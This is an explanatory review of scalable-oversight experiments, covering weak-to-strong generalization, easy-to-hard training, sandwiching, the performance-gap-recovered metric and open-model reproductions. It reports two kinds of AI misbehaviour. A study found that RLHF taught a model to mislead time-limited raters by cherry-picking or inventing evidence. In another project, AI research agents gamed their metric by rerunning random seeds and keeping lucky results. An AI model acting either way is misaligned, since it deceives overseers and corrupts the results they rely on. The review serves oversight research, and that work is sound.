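# Weak-to-strong, easy-to-hard and sandwiching experiments: how three oversight designs were copied and what the copies established

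## The problem and the three stand-in experiments

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described the aim as supervision that stays effective after models reach roughly human-level performance. Such methods are hard to test, because when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, gave this as their reason for working on questions that have known answers.

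Researchers therefore simulate the situation with a task they can grade. They withhold part of what they know from the supervisor, let the supervision run, and then use the withheld part to score the result. Three such designs have become standard. In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model trains a larger one. In easy-to-hard experiments, a model trains on easy problems and is tested on hard ones. In sandwiching experiments, people without expertise oversee a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the outcome. Many groups have since rerun all three with other models and tasks, but it is not obvious whether the reruns build on one another or only vary the setup.

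### Why human feedback needs a judge who can tell

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it much more briefly on examples of the behaviour they want.

Developers steer the finished product mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Human comparisons are the only step in this process that checks whether a response is correct. If people choose responses that only look right, the reward model learns to score such responses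 highly and the assistant learns to produce them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when raters choose badly. They distinguished three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and the automatic score that stands in for the rater during training. Training acts directly only on the score. The researchers taught a small language model with 7 billion parameters to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, then applied RLHF. They gave 35 recruited readers three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

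With a reward model built from public votes on chatbot responses, the readers' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for this task, the readers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. A programming version, with ten students and ten minutes per program, gave a similar result (errors rose from 31.3% to 45.7%), though its training reward was simulated by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

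These readers lacked time rather than ability, and the answer key came from other people who had no time limit. The study therefore demonstrates the mechanism on small models but leaves open how bad things get when the judge would fail even with plenty of time. Tasks of that kind already exist. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point to physics questions so specialised that people with a PhD, or studying for one, get as many as 40% of them wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a model that writes a million lines of intricate code. Reviewers would be unable to tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. By April 2026 Anthropic, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), was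 treating much the same example as a near prospect, since models already write vast amounts of code.

### Three ways of staging the problem

In the weak-to-strong design, a small model stands in for the human. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the small model on gold labels (labels taken as correct) and used it to label new examples. On many tasks they used soft labels, which record the small model's uncertainty by giving a probability, such as 0.8 for yes, instead of a flat yes or no. The team then fine-tuned a much larger model on these weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on gold labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. The small model is called the weak supervisor, the larger one the strong student, and the gold-trained copy's score the strong ceiling.

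A student might not be able to beat its supervisor under this arrangement, because training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. The hope is that the larger model already gained the needed ability in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to show it which task to do. In the 2023 experiments, students usually did score higher than their supervisors, a result called weak-to-strong generalization, but the margins varied widely.

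In the easy-to-hard design, the supervisor is reliable but can label only the easier problems. Hase and colleagues, for instance, fitted models to high-school science questions with correct answers and tested them on college questions. They compared the results with a ceiling, the same model fitted to labelled college questions, and a floor, the same model prompted "zero-shot", with only the question and no examples. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels. They gave the models worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They also trained reward models on the easy levels and used them to pick out good attempts at the hard ones, reasoning that checking a solution is easier than writing one.

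Sandwiching brings people back into the experiment. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed placing a model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable, and Bowman and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The non-experts may use the model in any way they like, but they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts inspect the result and compare it with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an existing answer key, which is far cheaper but doesn't directly measure the best result expert supervision could have achieved.

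| | Weak-to-strong | Easy-to-hard | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | A smaller model, often wrong | People or answer keys, reliable on easy problems only | Non-experts, with the model's help |
| What researchers withhold | Gold labels for the student's training data | Gold labels for the hard problems | The experts' help and writings |
| Floor | The supervisor's own score | The same model without training on the task | Non-experts alone and the model alone |
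| Ceiling | The same strong model trained on gold labels | The same model trained on hard problems, or on all levels | The same model under expert supervision |
| Scoring | Gold labels, usually as a share of the gap recovered | Accuracy on hard problems, sometimes as a share of a gap | Expert grading or an existing answer key |

The designs differ most in the kind of bad supervision they imitate. A weak-to-strong student trains on labels that contain errors, most often on problems that are too hard for its supervisor. An easy-to-hard model trains on labels that are, in principle, all correct, but it gets no guidance on the hard problems. A good easy-to-hard result therefore doesn't show that a model would do well under a supervisor who keeps labelling problems beyond their ability, as an overconfident human would.

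Weak-to-strong experiments are much the easiest of the three to copy because they need only two models and a dataset with known answers. Burns and colleagues listed among the design's advantages that it works with any pair of models and any task, and that researchers can run one experiment after another quickly. Sandwiching in its full form needs two groups of people, one of them expensive.

### Performance gap recovered, and where it breaks

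Weak-to-strong studies mostly report one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.5, because the student has made up 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling. PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. It is negative when the student does worse than the supervisor and above 1 when the student does better than the ceiling.

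PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, because any error in the student's score is divided by that gap. If the supervisor scores 78 and the ceiling is 80, a student at 79 again has a PGR of 0.5, but a one-point chance error in the student's score could move it to 0 or 1. In the first example, the same error would have moved PGR by only 0.05. Errors in the supervisor and ceiling scores also distort PGR. If the supervisor here scored 77 on a rerun, the student's PGR would be 0.67, and if it scored 79, the PGR would be 0.

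Published results follow this pattern. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 has a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The uncertainty is nearly five times as large for PGR, about what a gap of 21 points would produce, and a gap that size is comfortable. Mallen and colleagues ran into the extreme case. They fine-tuned language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and tested whether probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could still recover the right answer. On one of their datasets the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64, and PGR across their probing methods ranged from 5.38 down to −23.80. These values are meaningless because there was no gap to recover. Mallen and colleagues averaged the raw scores before taking any ratio, which is sound practice and gave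 a sensible overall PGR of 0.75 for their best probe, but it doesn't make PGR meaningful on that dataset.

One defence is to pick models that are far apart. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their two models partly because of the substantial gap between them. Some of the agents still exploited noise by trying many random seeds (arbitrary numbers that fix, among other things, the order of the training examples), keeping the model that did best by chance, and training the next one on its output.

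PGR can also mislead when the measurements are exact, because its floor is the weak supervisor. Hase and colleagues found that a strong model with no training on the task can do much better than a trained weak one. Put invented numbers on it: supervisor 60, student 70, ceiling 80, and the strong model, merely prompted, 72. PGR is 0.5, and the weak labels have made the strong model worse. For this reason Hase and colleagues put the untrained strong model at the floor of their own measure, the supervision gap recovered:

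SGR = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

By that formula, with the student standing in for the easy-trained model, the same case comes out at −0.25.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper that restates PGR in terms of error rates, also uses a different comparison. Its "outperforming ratio" compares the student with the same strong model trained on the few correct labels available. If the ratio is below 1, the weak supervisor was not worth using, because fine-tuning on those correct labels would have done better with less computation.

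The ceiling is also a problem, because it is the score of one training run and a better run would raise it. Sun and colleagues chose not to use PGR or SGR because some of their models trained only on easy problems beat models trained on all difficulty levels. When Burns and colleagues gave their students an extra round of unsupervised fine-tuning, they gave the ceiling model the same round, since it improved that model too. A study that gives the extra round only to the students overstates the recovery.

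### How a copied experiment can add something

A later study can build on an earlier one in five ways, but most follow-up papers do so in only one or two.

The simplest kind of copy repeats the experiment with other models. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own unreleased models and, for one of their three tasks, a proprietary dataset. If an independent group finds an effect in the same direction and of roughly the same size with open models, it has learned something the original could not establish.

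The next step is to compare old and new methods on the same data, with the same weak supervisor and the same ceiling. This is necessary because both ends of the PGR scale depend on the models and the dataset, so a method with a PGR of 0.6 in one paper may well be worse than a method with 0.4 in another. Wen, Qiu and colleagues made this comparison for four earlier methods on one dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

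Explaining why students beat their supervisors takes more than improving their scores, because the explanation should let us predict where they won't. Burns and colleagues wrote that strong benchmark results alone would not justify the trust that high-stakes uses require. They also listed as an open question why their own results were so much better on standard language tasks than on reward modelling.

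A result transfers if it holds outside the conditions that produced it. The milder check is an out-of-distribution test, in which the test examples come from a different source than the training examples. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, for example, trained their mathematics models on problems from one large collection and tested them on problems from a well-known American competition. A more severe check changes the whole setting. When the same team applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

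That result is also an example of the last sign, recorded failure. Researchers typically publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that did not, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues remark. A reader who sees twenty successful variants of an experiment and no failed ones cannot tell how often the experiment succeeds.

A literature full of near-copies can also reasonably be seen as useful, because repeatedly varying the models, tasks and supervisors shows where an effect holds and where it stops, even if each variation looks minor.

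## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways to make models that are smarter than people do what people intend. The team's first paper, released on 14 December 2023, introduced the weak-to-strong design, which Burns and colleagues called a new research direction in the announcement. In a preview a few days earlier, they wrote that some alignment researchers worked on theory, which addressed future models but gave them no experiments to learn from. Others experimented on current models and mostly ignored problems that only future models would raise. The team wanted quick experiments that shared at least one feature with the future problem, a supervisor less capable than the model it trains.

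Researchers had long trained one model on another's labels. In a few studies the student was at least as capable as its teacher, but it started from scratch and also saw correct labels. Burns and colleagues instead used a pretrained student far more capable than its teacher and gave it no correct labels. *A review of weak to strong generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits them with introducing the problem in this form. Later weak-to-strong studies have largely kept their arrangement, so even the small choices they made in 2023 have affected later work.

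### The supervisor, the student and the ceiling

Burns and colleagues split the examples in each language dataset in half. The weak supervisor trained on the gold labels of the first half and then labelled the second. A model partly memorises its training examples, so its labels for those would be more accurate than its labels for new ones. The team also kept related examples, such as those that share a question, in the same half.

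The strong student trained on the second half with only the supervisor's labels, and another copy of the same large model trained on gold labels to set the ceiling. In the language runs, the team trained for up to two epochs, or passes over the data. They decided when to stop by checking the student against the supervisor's labels on examples set aside from training, because a real overseer would have no correct labels to check against.

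All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and a pretraining dataset but differ in size. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The family does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from the GPT-4 family that performs about as well as GPT-2.

The team tested the design on three kinds of task. The largest group was 22 public language datasets, on subjects including science, commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment. The team converted each dataset to yes/no questions. For instance, they split a multiple-choice question into one example for each possible answer, labeled by whether that answer is right. They balanced the two classes so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. The published charts identify the datasets by number instead of name,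 for confidentiality, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare their results with OpenAI's on individual datasets.

The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, and the team tested both on 5,000 more. The model had to write out a move, and the supervisor's label was the move to which it gave the highest probability. All the students had been pretrained on data that included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher.

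For reward modelling, the team used comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model scores each of two responses, and the difference between the scores is converted into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. Burns and colleagues treated accuracy at predicting people's preferences as the goal and did not go on to train an assistant with these reward models.

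The team evaluated students against gold labels many times while developing its methods, but it reduced the risk of tuning them to the test by holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets.

### What plain fine-tuning recovered

The simplest method, which Burns and colleagues call naive fine-tuning, is to fine-tune the student on the weak labels and do nothing else. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

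The language datasets gave the best results. The median PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. In a later talk, Burns and colleagues gave an example in which a GPT-2-level model scored about 62% after training on gold labels and GPT-4 scored about 90%. With those two scores, a student with a PGR of 25% would score 69%, and one with a PGR of 50% would score 76%.

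On chess, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR does not show this because it measures improvement over the supervisor.

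Reward modelling gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. The accuracies on the team's chart all lie between about 60% and 72%, so a tenth of the gap is a gain of about one percentage point at most.

Reward modeling is the task closest to how developers train assistants today. Burns and colleagues concluded from it in December 2023 that RLHF without further work would "likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the 2024 version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they changed this to "may scale poorly". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Low accuracy in a reward model is a bad sign, but the team did not measure how an assistant behaves after training against one.

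An audience member at the preview talk raised a different objection to the language results, asking whether a strong model that can already do the task would do better if researchers ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that prompting without training is competitive only for the very largest models, such as GPT-4. This answers the objection for most pairings in the study, but the best-known results have GPT-4 as the student.

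The team tested few-shot prompting on seven of the language datasets. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to the performance of fine-tuning on gold labels on many of the tasks. When a weak supervisor supplied the five labels instead, prompting the largest students matched or beat naive fine-tuning on thousands of weak labels. The weak labels may therefore contribute less to the largest students' performance than one would infer from PGR. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting does unusually well here because the pretraining data contained similar questions, one of several disanalogies they list between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models.

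### Three fixes, each for one kind of task

#### Bootstrapping on chess

Chess students did well when the step from supervisor to student was small and badly when it was large, which suggests taking several small steps. Researchers had discussed this idea, called bootstrapping, for years as a way to align very capable models. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for an even larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues put two models between the supervisor and the final student and used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step.

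On chess, accuracy levelled off as students got larger with naive fine-tuning but kept rising with bootstrapping. The gains on language tasks were small, and reward modelling did not improve. The team's explanation is that chess was the only setting where performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so it is the only one where small steps have an advantage over one large step. The 2024 version adds the untested question of whether training each model on the previous model's output eventually degrades the models.

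#### The confidence loss on language tasks

Naive fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the supervisor, mistakes included. The auxiliary confidence loss also rewards it for trusting its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard training loss that grows as the model's probability moves away from the target. f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction converted to a yes-or-no answer, 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

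The team raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest. They reset t for each batch so that exactly half of its examples counted as yes.

The same loss can be written as cross-entropy with a single, blended target:

target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x)

If the supervisor puts the probability of yes at 0.2 and the student puts it at 0.9, naive fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, and assuming 0.9 is above the threshold, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student keeps its answer. Once α has reached 0.75, the target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's own yes-or-no answer, whatever the supervisor's label. The weak labels can therefore reverse the student's answer only early in training, while α is small. After that they affect only the student's confidence.

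With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In their summary of findings, Burns and colleagues report that naive fine-tuning recovers about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, which would make the gain nearer 30 points than 55. According to the team's announcement, the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which suggests that the remaining fifth of the gap to GPT-4 covers a large difference in ability.

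The loss made smaller students slightly worse, presumably because their own answers are less reliable. Pavel Izmailov, who presented the results with Burns in the later talk, said that it also hurt performance on two or three of the 22 datasets. These tended to be unusual datasets on which larger models did not steadily improve even with gold labels. The loss did not help reward models.

The method forces half of the answers in each batch to be yes, which gives the student information about how often the answer is yes. The team found that this balancing usually made little difference but mattered a lot in a few settings. It suits yes/no questions with balanced answers but is impractical when there are many possible answers, as with chess moves.

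#### Generative fine-tuning for reward models

For reward models, the team tried to make the task more "salient", meaning easier to draw out of the student. They took the ChatGPT comparison data, discarded the human preference labels, and fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations, including both the good and the bad responses. They then trained it on weak labels.

This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, with the ceiling model given the same extra round. It was the only one of the three fixes that helped on reward modelling, and most of the gap remained. Some of the gain may have come from a leak, because people or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so the student was trained on better work than its supervisor could produce. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested collecting responses only from weaker models, but they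 did not test that version.

The OpenAI team found evidence that training on weak labels makes a task more salient to the strong model. On a subset of the language datasets, a linear probe trained on the strong model with gold labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels. When the team first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the same kind of probe with gold labels, accuracy rose to 78%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract with a linear probe. Because the probe needed gold labels, the result is evidence about how the strong model changes internally, not a method for supervising it.

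#### What did not help

Burns and colleagues also reported the methods that did not beat naive fine-tuning. They tried stronger regularization (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely), updating only a small part of the model, averaging its weights over the course of training, and loss functions designed for noisy labels. They also had the student rephrase each question and trained it to answer both versions consistently.

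Training only on the examples where the supervisor was most confident helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but the benefit disappeared once their accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The team did not tune these methods thoroughly, so their failure is only weak evidence that they can't work.

### How far students copied their supervisors

It is odd that naive fine-tuning works at all. Izmailov pointed out that a large network has room for a copy of the small one, so with unlimited data and training time the student should make the same predictions as its supervisor, giving a PGR of zero. The student can therefore outperform its supervisor only if training stops before that point.

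Burns and colleagues saw students begin to copy their supervisors during training. In reward modelling, where students went through the data only once, those with much weaker supervisors improved at first, then got worse well before the end of that pass. Students close in size to their supervisors generally kept improving. The researchers call the decline overfitting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later ran its own weak-to-strong experiments, explained that the student overfits to the supervisor, and that the damage appears on questions neither model has trained on. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model memorises particular training examples.

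If students get worse partway through training, the obvious remedy is to stop at their best point. To measure how much this could help, the team checked each student against the gold test labels throughout training and kept its best score. This raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling. On language tasks, it raised PGR by about 15 points compared with the end of training and about 10 compared with stopping according to the weak labels.

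Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because the method uses correct labels to decide when to stop, while the experiment simulates a situation in which nobody has them. It also picks the best of many noisy scores on the test questions, which slightly exaggerates how good the student is. The method is still useful for measuring how much copying the supervisor hurts the student's performance. When the team combined it with generative fine-tuning, PGR on reward modelling reached 30% to 40%, comparable to the other tasks. Part of that result depends on the correct labels, so no method that works without them achieved it.

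The same measurement is evidence that the confidence loss works as intended, by making the student copy fewer of its supervisor's errors. For the largest gaps between supervisor and student on language tasks, stopping training at the best true score beat stopping by weak labels by about 15 points of PGR under naive fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

A more direct measure is supervisor-student agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. If a supervisor gets 60% of yes/no questions right, a perfect student agrees with it on only those 60%. Under naive fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task, so students were copying some of the supervisor's mistakes.

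The confidence loss made the student agree with its supervisor less often, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor's.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. A larger model normally fits its training data better, and here the training data included the mistakes. Izmailov said the team had not expected this result and did not fully understand it. On yes/no questions, it partly follows from the rise in accuracy, since a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is right. But agreement with the supervisor also fell with student size on reward modelling and on chess, where a student can disagree with a wrong move and still choose another wrong one.

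The team's tentative explanation is that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Earlier researchers had noticed something similar when training models to imitate other models. If the explanation is right, the gains depend on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes as well as the number. Preliminary tests with artificial labels were consistent with this. When the team made the supervisor's answer trivial to copy by writing it into the question, the average PGR under naive fine-tuning dropped to almost exactly zero.

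## Repeating the experiment with open models and shared code

Other groups could repeat only part of this work. OpenAI kept the small GPT-4-family models private, so nobody outside the company could rerun the original supervisor-student pairs. It also kept the ChatGPT comparison data private, so outsiders can't check whether students recover only about a tenth of the performance gap on it.

The language datasets and the chess puzzles are public. Burns and colleagues listed the sources of all 22 language datasets but didn't say which numbered chart belongs to which dataset. They also tuned their methods on eight datasets that the paper identifies only by these numbers, so outsiders can't tell which published results come from data used for tuning.

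Closed weights also limit what researchers can try on OpenAI's commercial models. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on a weaker model's answers. They could not use the auxiliary confidence loss, because a custom training loss requires access to the weights. Instead, they gave each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. This only loosely resembles the confidence loss, which updates the student's own answer throughout training.

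### What the released code fixes

OpenAI published code with the paper in a repository called openai/weak-to-strong. It contains a re-implementation for yes/no tasks and a separate experiment on images, but omits chess and OpenAI's form of reward modelling. Burns and colleagues warn that the code is "not well tested" and doesn't use exactly the paper's settings. In their experience, it gives qualitatively similar results when the models differ greatly in size and the user averages over several seeds.

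The user supplies a list of models, ordered from weak to strong. The main script trains each model on gold labels, then again on labels from itself and every model before it in the list. The ready-made settings run from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to Qwen-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

Unless the user chooses otherwise, the code uses SciQ, a collection of science questions. It shows the model each question with either the correct answer or a wrong one, picked at random, and the model judges whether the answer is right. The code takes up to 20,000 examples and trains with the ordinary loss. Four other datasets come with it:

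- Amazon Polarity, product reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative
- BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage
- CosmosQA, multiple-choice questions about a short text
- Anthropic's human preference data for chatbot responses

The code uses public preference data, but its task differs from OpenAI's reward modelling task. The model sees only one conversation from each pair and must predict whether people preferred it to the other. OpenAI's reward models scored both responses. A poor result on this version is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's poor result.

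Users can choose between the ordinary loss, the confidence loss and a "product" loss, which multiplies the supervisor's probability by the student's own and rescales the result to make the training target. The code's confidence loss differs from the paper's. In the code, the weight on the student's own answer rises to 0.05 over the first tenth of training and then jumps to 0.5 for students of every size. In the paper, it rose gradually and went higher for the largest students. The code also sets the share of yes answers to match the supervisor's labels, whereas the paper fixed it at half.

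The code also omits the paper's early stopping on weak labels and trains to the end with every loss function, which could lower the students' scores.

A notebook in the repository plots one line for each supervisor, showing how student accuracy changes with the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on gold labels. It prints the median PGR for each loss next to the lines. It leaves out pairs in which the supervisor does as well as the larger model trained on gold labels, because PGR makes no sense there. Pairs with a very small gap between the two stay in, though the median limits how much they can distort the result.

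Later papers copied many of these choices. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses SciQ and Amazon Polarity, although Amazon Polarity is not among the 22 datasets in OpenAI's paper. It also uses the repository's learning rates for the two smallest GPT-2 models. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights.) *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reuses most of the code to train Qwen-7B on labels from 28 small models. It keeps the default learning rates, which a comment in the code describes as "not particularly tuned".

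Shared code makes results easier to compare, but any flaw in its defaults can affect every study that uses them. Agreement between two studies is therefore weaker evidence if they run the same code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues have released the code for their automated research project, so researchers now have at least one alternative.

### EleutherAI's reproduction

EleutherAI ran the broadest test on open models. Its code is based partly on OpenAI's, but the team changed enough to make the experiment more than a rerun. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. The team used OpenAI's 22 language datasets, with SciQ in two versions (with and without a passage of supporting evidence), and added two more datasets, for a total of 25.

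EleutherAI fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of added ones. As OpenAI did in its experiments, though not in its released code, EleutherAI used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training the student. It scored models by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that ranks the examples correctly but sets the cutoff between yes and no in the wrong place loses accuracy but no AUC. EleutherAI's PGR values are therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

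PGR was above zero on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. Three of the four come from ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and the fourth is OpenBookQA, which tests science knowledge. A near-perfect score on OpenBookQA is surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, and the team's data formatting may have revealed the answers. Leaving these four datasets out was the right choice in any case.

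Unless they stated otherwise, the EleutherAI researchers trained students with the confidence loss at a weight of 0.5, so the result on the 21 datasets seems to describe those students and not naively fine-tuned ones. Naive fine-tuning would probably give similar results, because the two losses performed similarly at this scale.

When the team compared the two directly, the confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. A fair coin would land heads 16 or more times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time, but a count of wins doesn't reflect their size. A paired t-test, which looks at the average difference, gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = .079, both above the usual threshold of .05. The five datasets on which the confidence loss did worse must therefore include some of the larger differences. EleutherAI concluded that it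 had only weak evidence that the loss helps on a typical dataset of this kind.

The team's other ideas did no better. Most of them try to make the student rely more on what it learned in pretraining and less on the weak labels:

- **Relabelling by the student.** The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
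- **Entropy loss.** This works like the confidence loss but uses the student's probability as it stands, without rounding it to yes or no. It was not convincingly better than the ordinary loss.
- **Confidence window.** The student trained only on examples it was unsure about. This was not convincingly better either.
- **Probes.** The team trained probes on the strong model's internal activity, using the weak labels. It tried them as replacements for the student, as a source of new labels and as a filter to remove the 10% of examples on which the probe disagreed most with the supervisor. All three uses did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets.

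The researchers varied the probes' settings and the layer of the model from which they read, but found nothing clearly better.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. This would explain why so many different ideas failed, but it's hard to test. When a student scores below the ceiling model, which was trained on gold labels, the experiment can't show whether the weak labels failed to draw out some of the student's knowledge or the gold labels taught the ceiling model something new. The failures are also consistent with the simpler explanation that these particular methods don't work very well.

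The EleutherAI researchers warned that their negative results might not hold for larger models. They estimated where their models would fall on OpenAI's chart for the confidence loss by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size. On those assumptions, GPT-4 used about 60,000 times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, and Qwen1.5 0.5B is close to the smallest model in OpenAI's series. OpenAI also found that the confidence loss made little difference in that part of the chart. The EleutherAI result therefore neither contradicts nor confirms OpenAI's large gain with GPT-4.

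### The basic effect on other models

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) report the clearest numbers from OpenAI's released code in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. At Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, they ran the code with its default settings on three of its datasets, using Qwen-14B as the student and either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR, naive fine-tuning | PGR, confidence loss |
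|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 93.4% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 89.9% | 4% | −11% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 89.7% | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 93.4% | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 89.9% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 89.7% | 21% | 21% |

The naive student beat its supervisor in all six cases. The margins were similar to OpenAI's on SciQ but much smaller on BoolQ, where the student supervised by GPT-2 gained only one percentage point. OpenAI found that PGR on language tasks rises with the size of the supervisor, but here it rose only on BoolQ.

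The GPT-2 result on BoolQ may reflect the data more than the models. OpenAI balanced its datasets so that guessing would give 50% accuracy, but the released code doesn't balance BoolQ's answers. If yes is the more common answer, a supervisor with 65% accuracy may have learned little more than to say yes, and the student could learn almost nothing from its labels.

The effect also appears when models write out solutions to mathematics problems, but its size varies widely. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), researchers used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to supervise the 70-billion-parameter version. Before they applied their own method, PGR was 7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 36% on the harder MATH dataset. With a pair of DeepSeek models, it was 51% and 66% on the same datasets.

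The researchers' own method raised the Llama student's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.2% to 81.5% and its PGR from 7.19% to 120.5%. If the supervisor and the ceiling stayed the same, these figures imply that they were only about 5.6 points apart. A PGR of 7% is therefore a gain of about 0.4 points over the supervisor, which could easily be chance.

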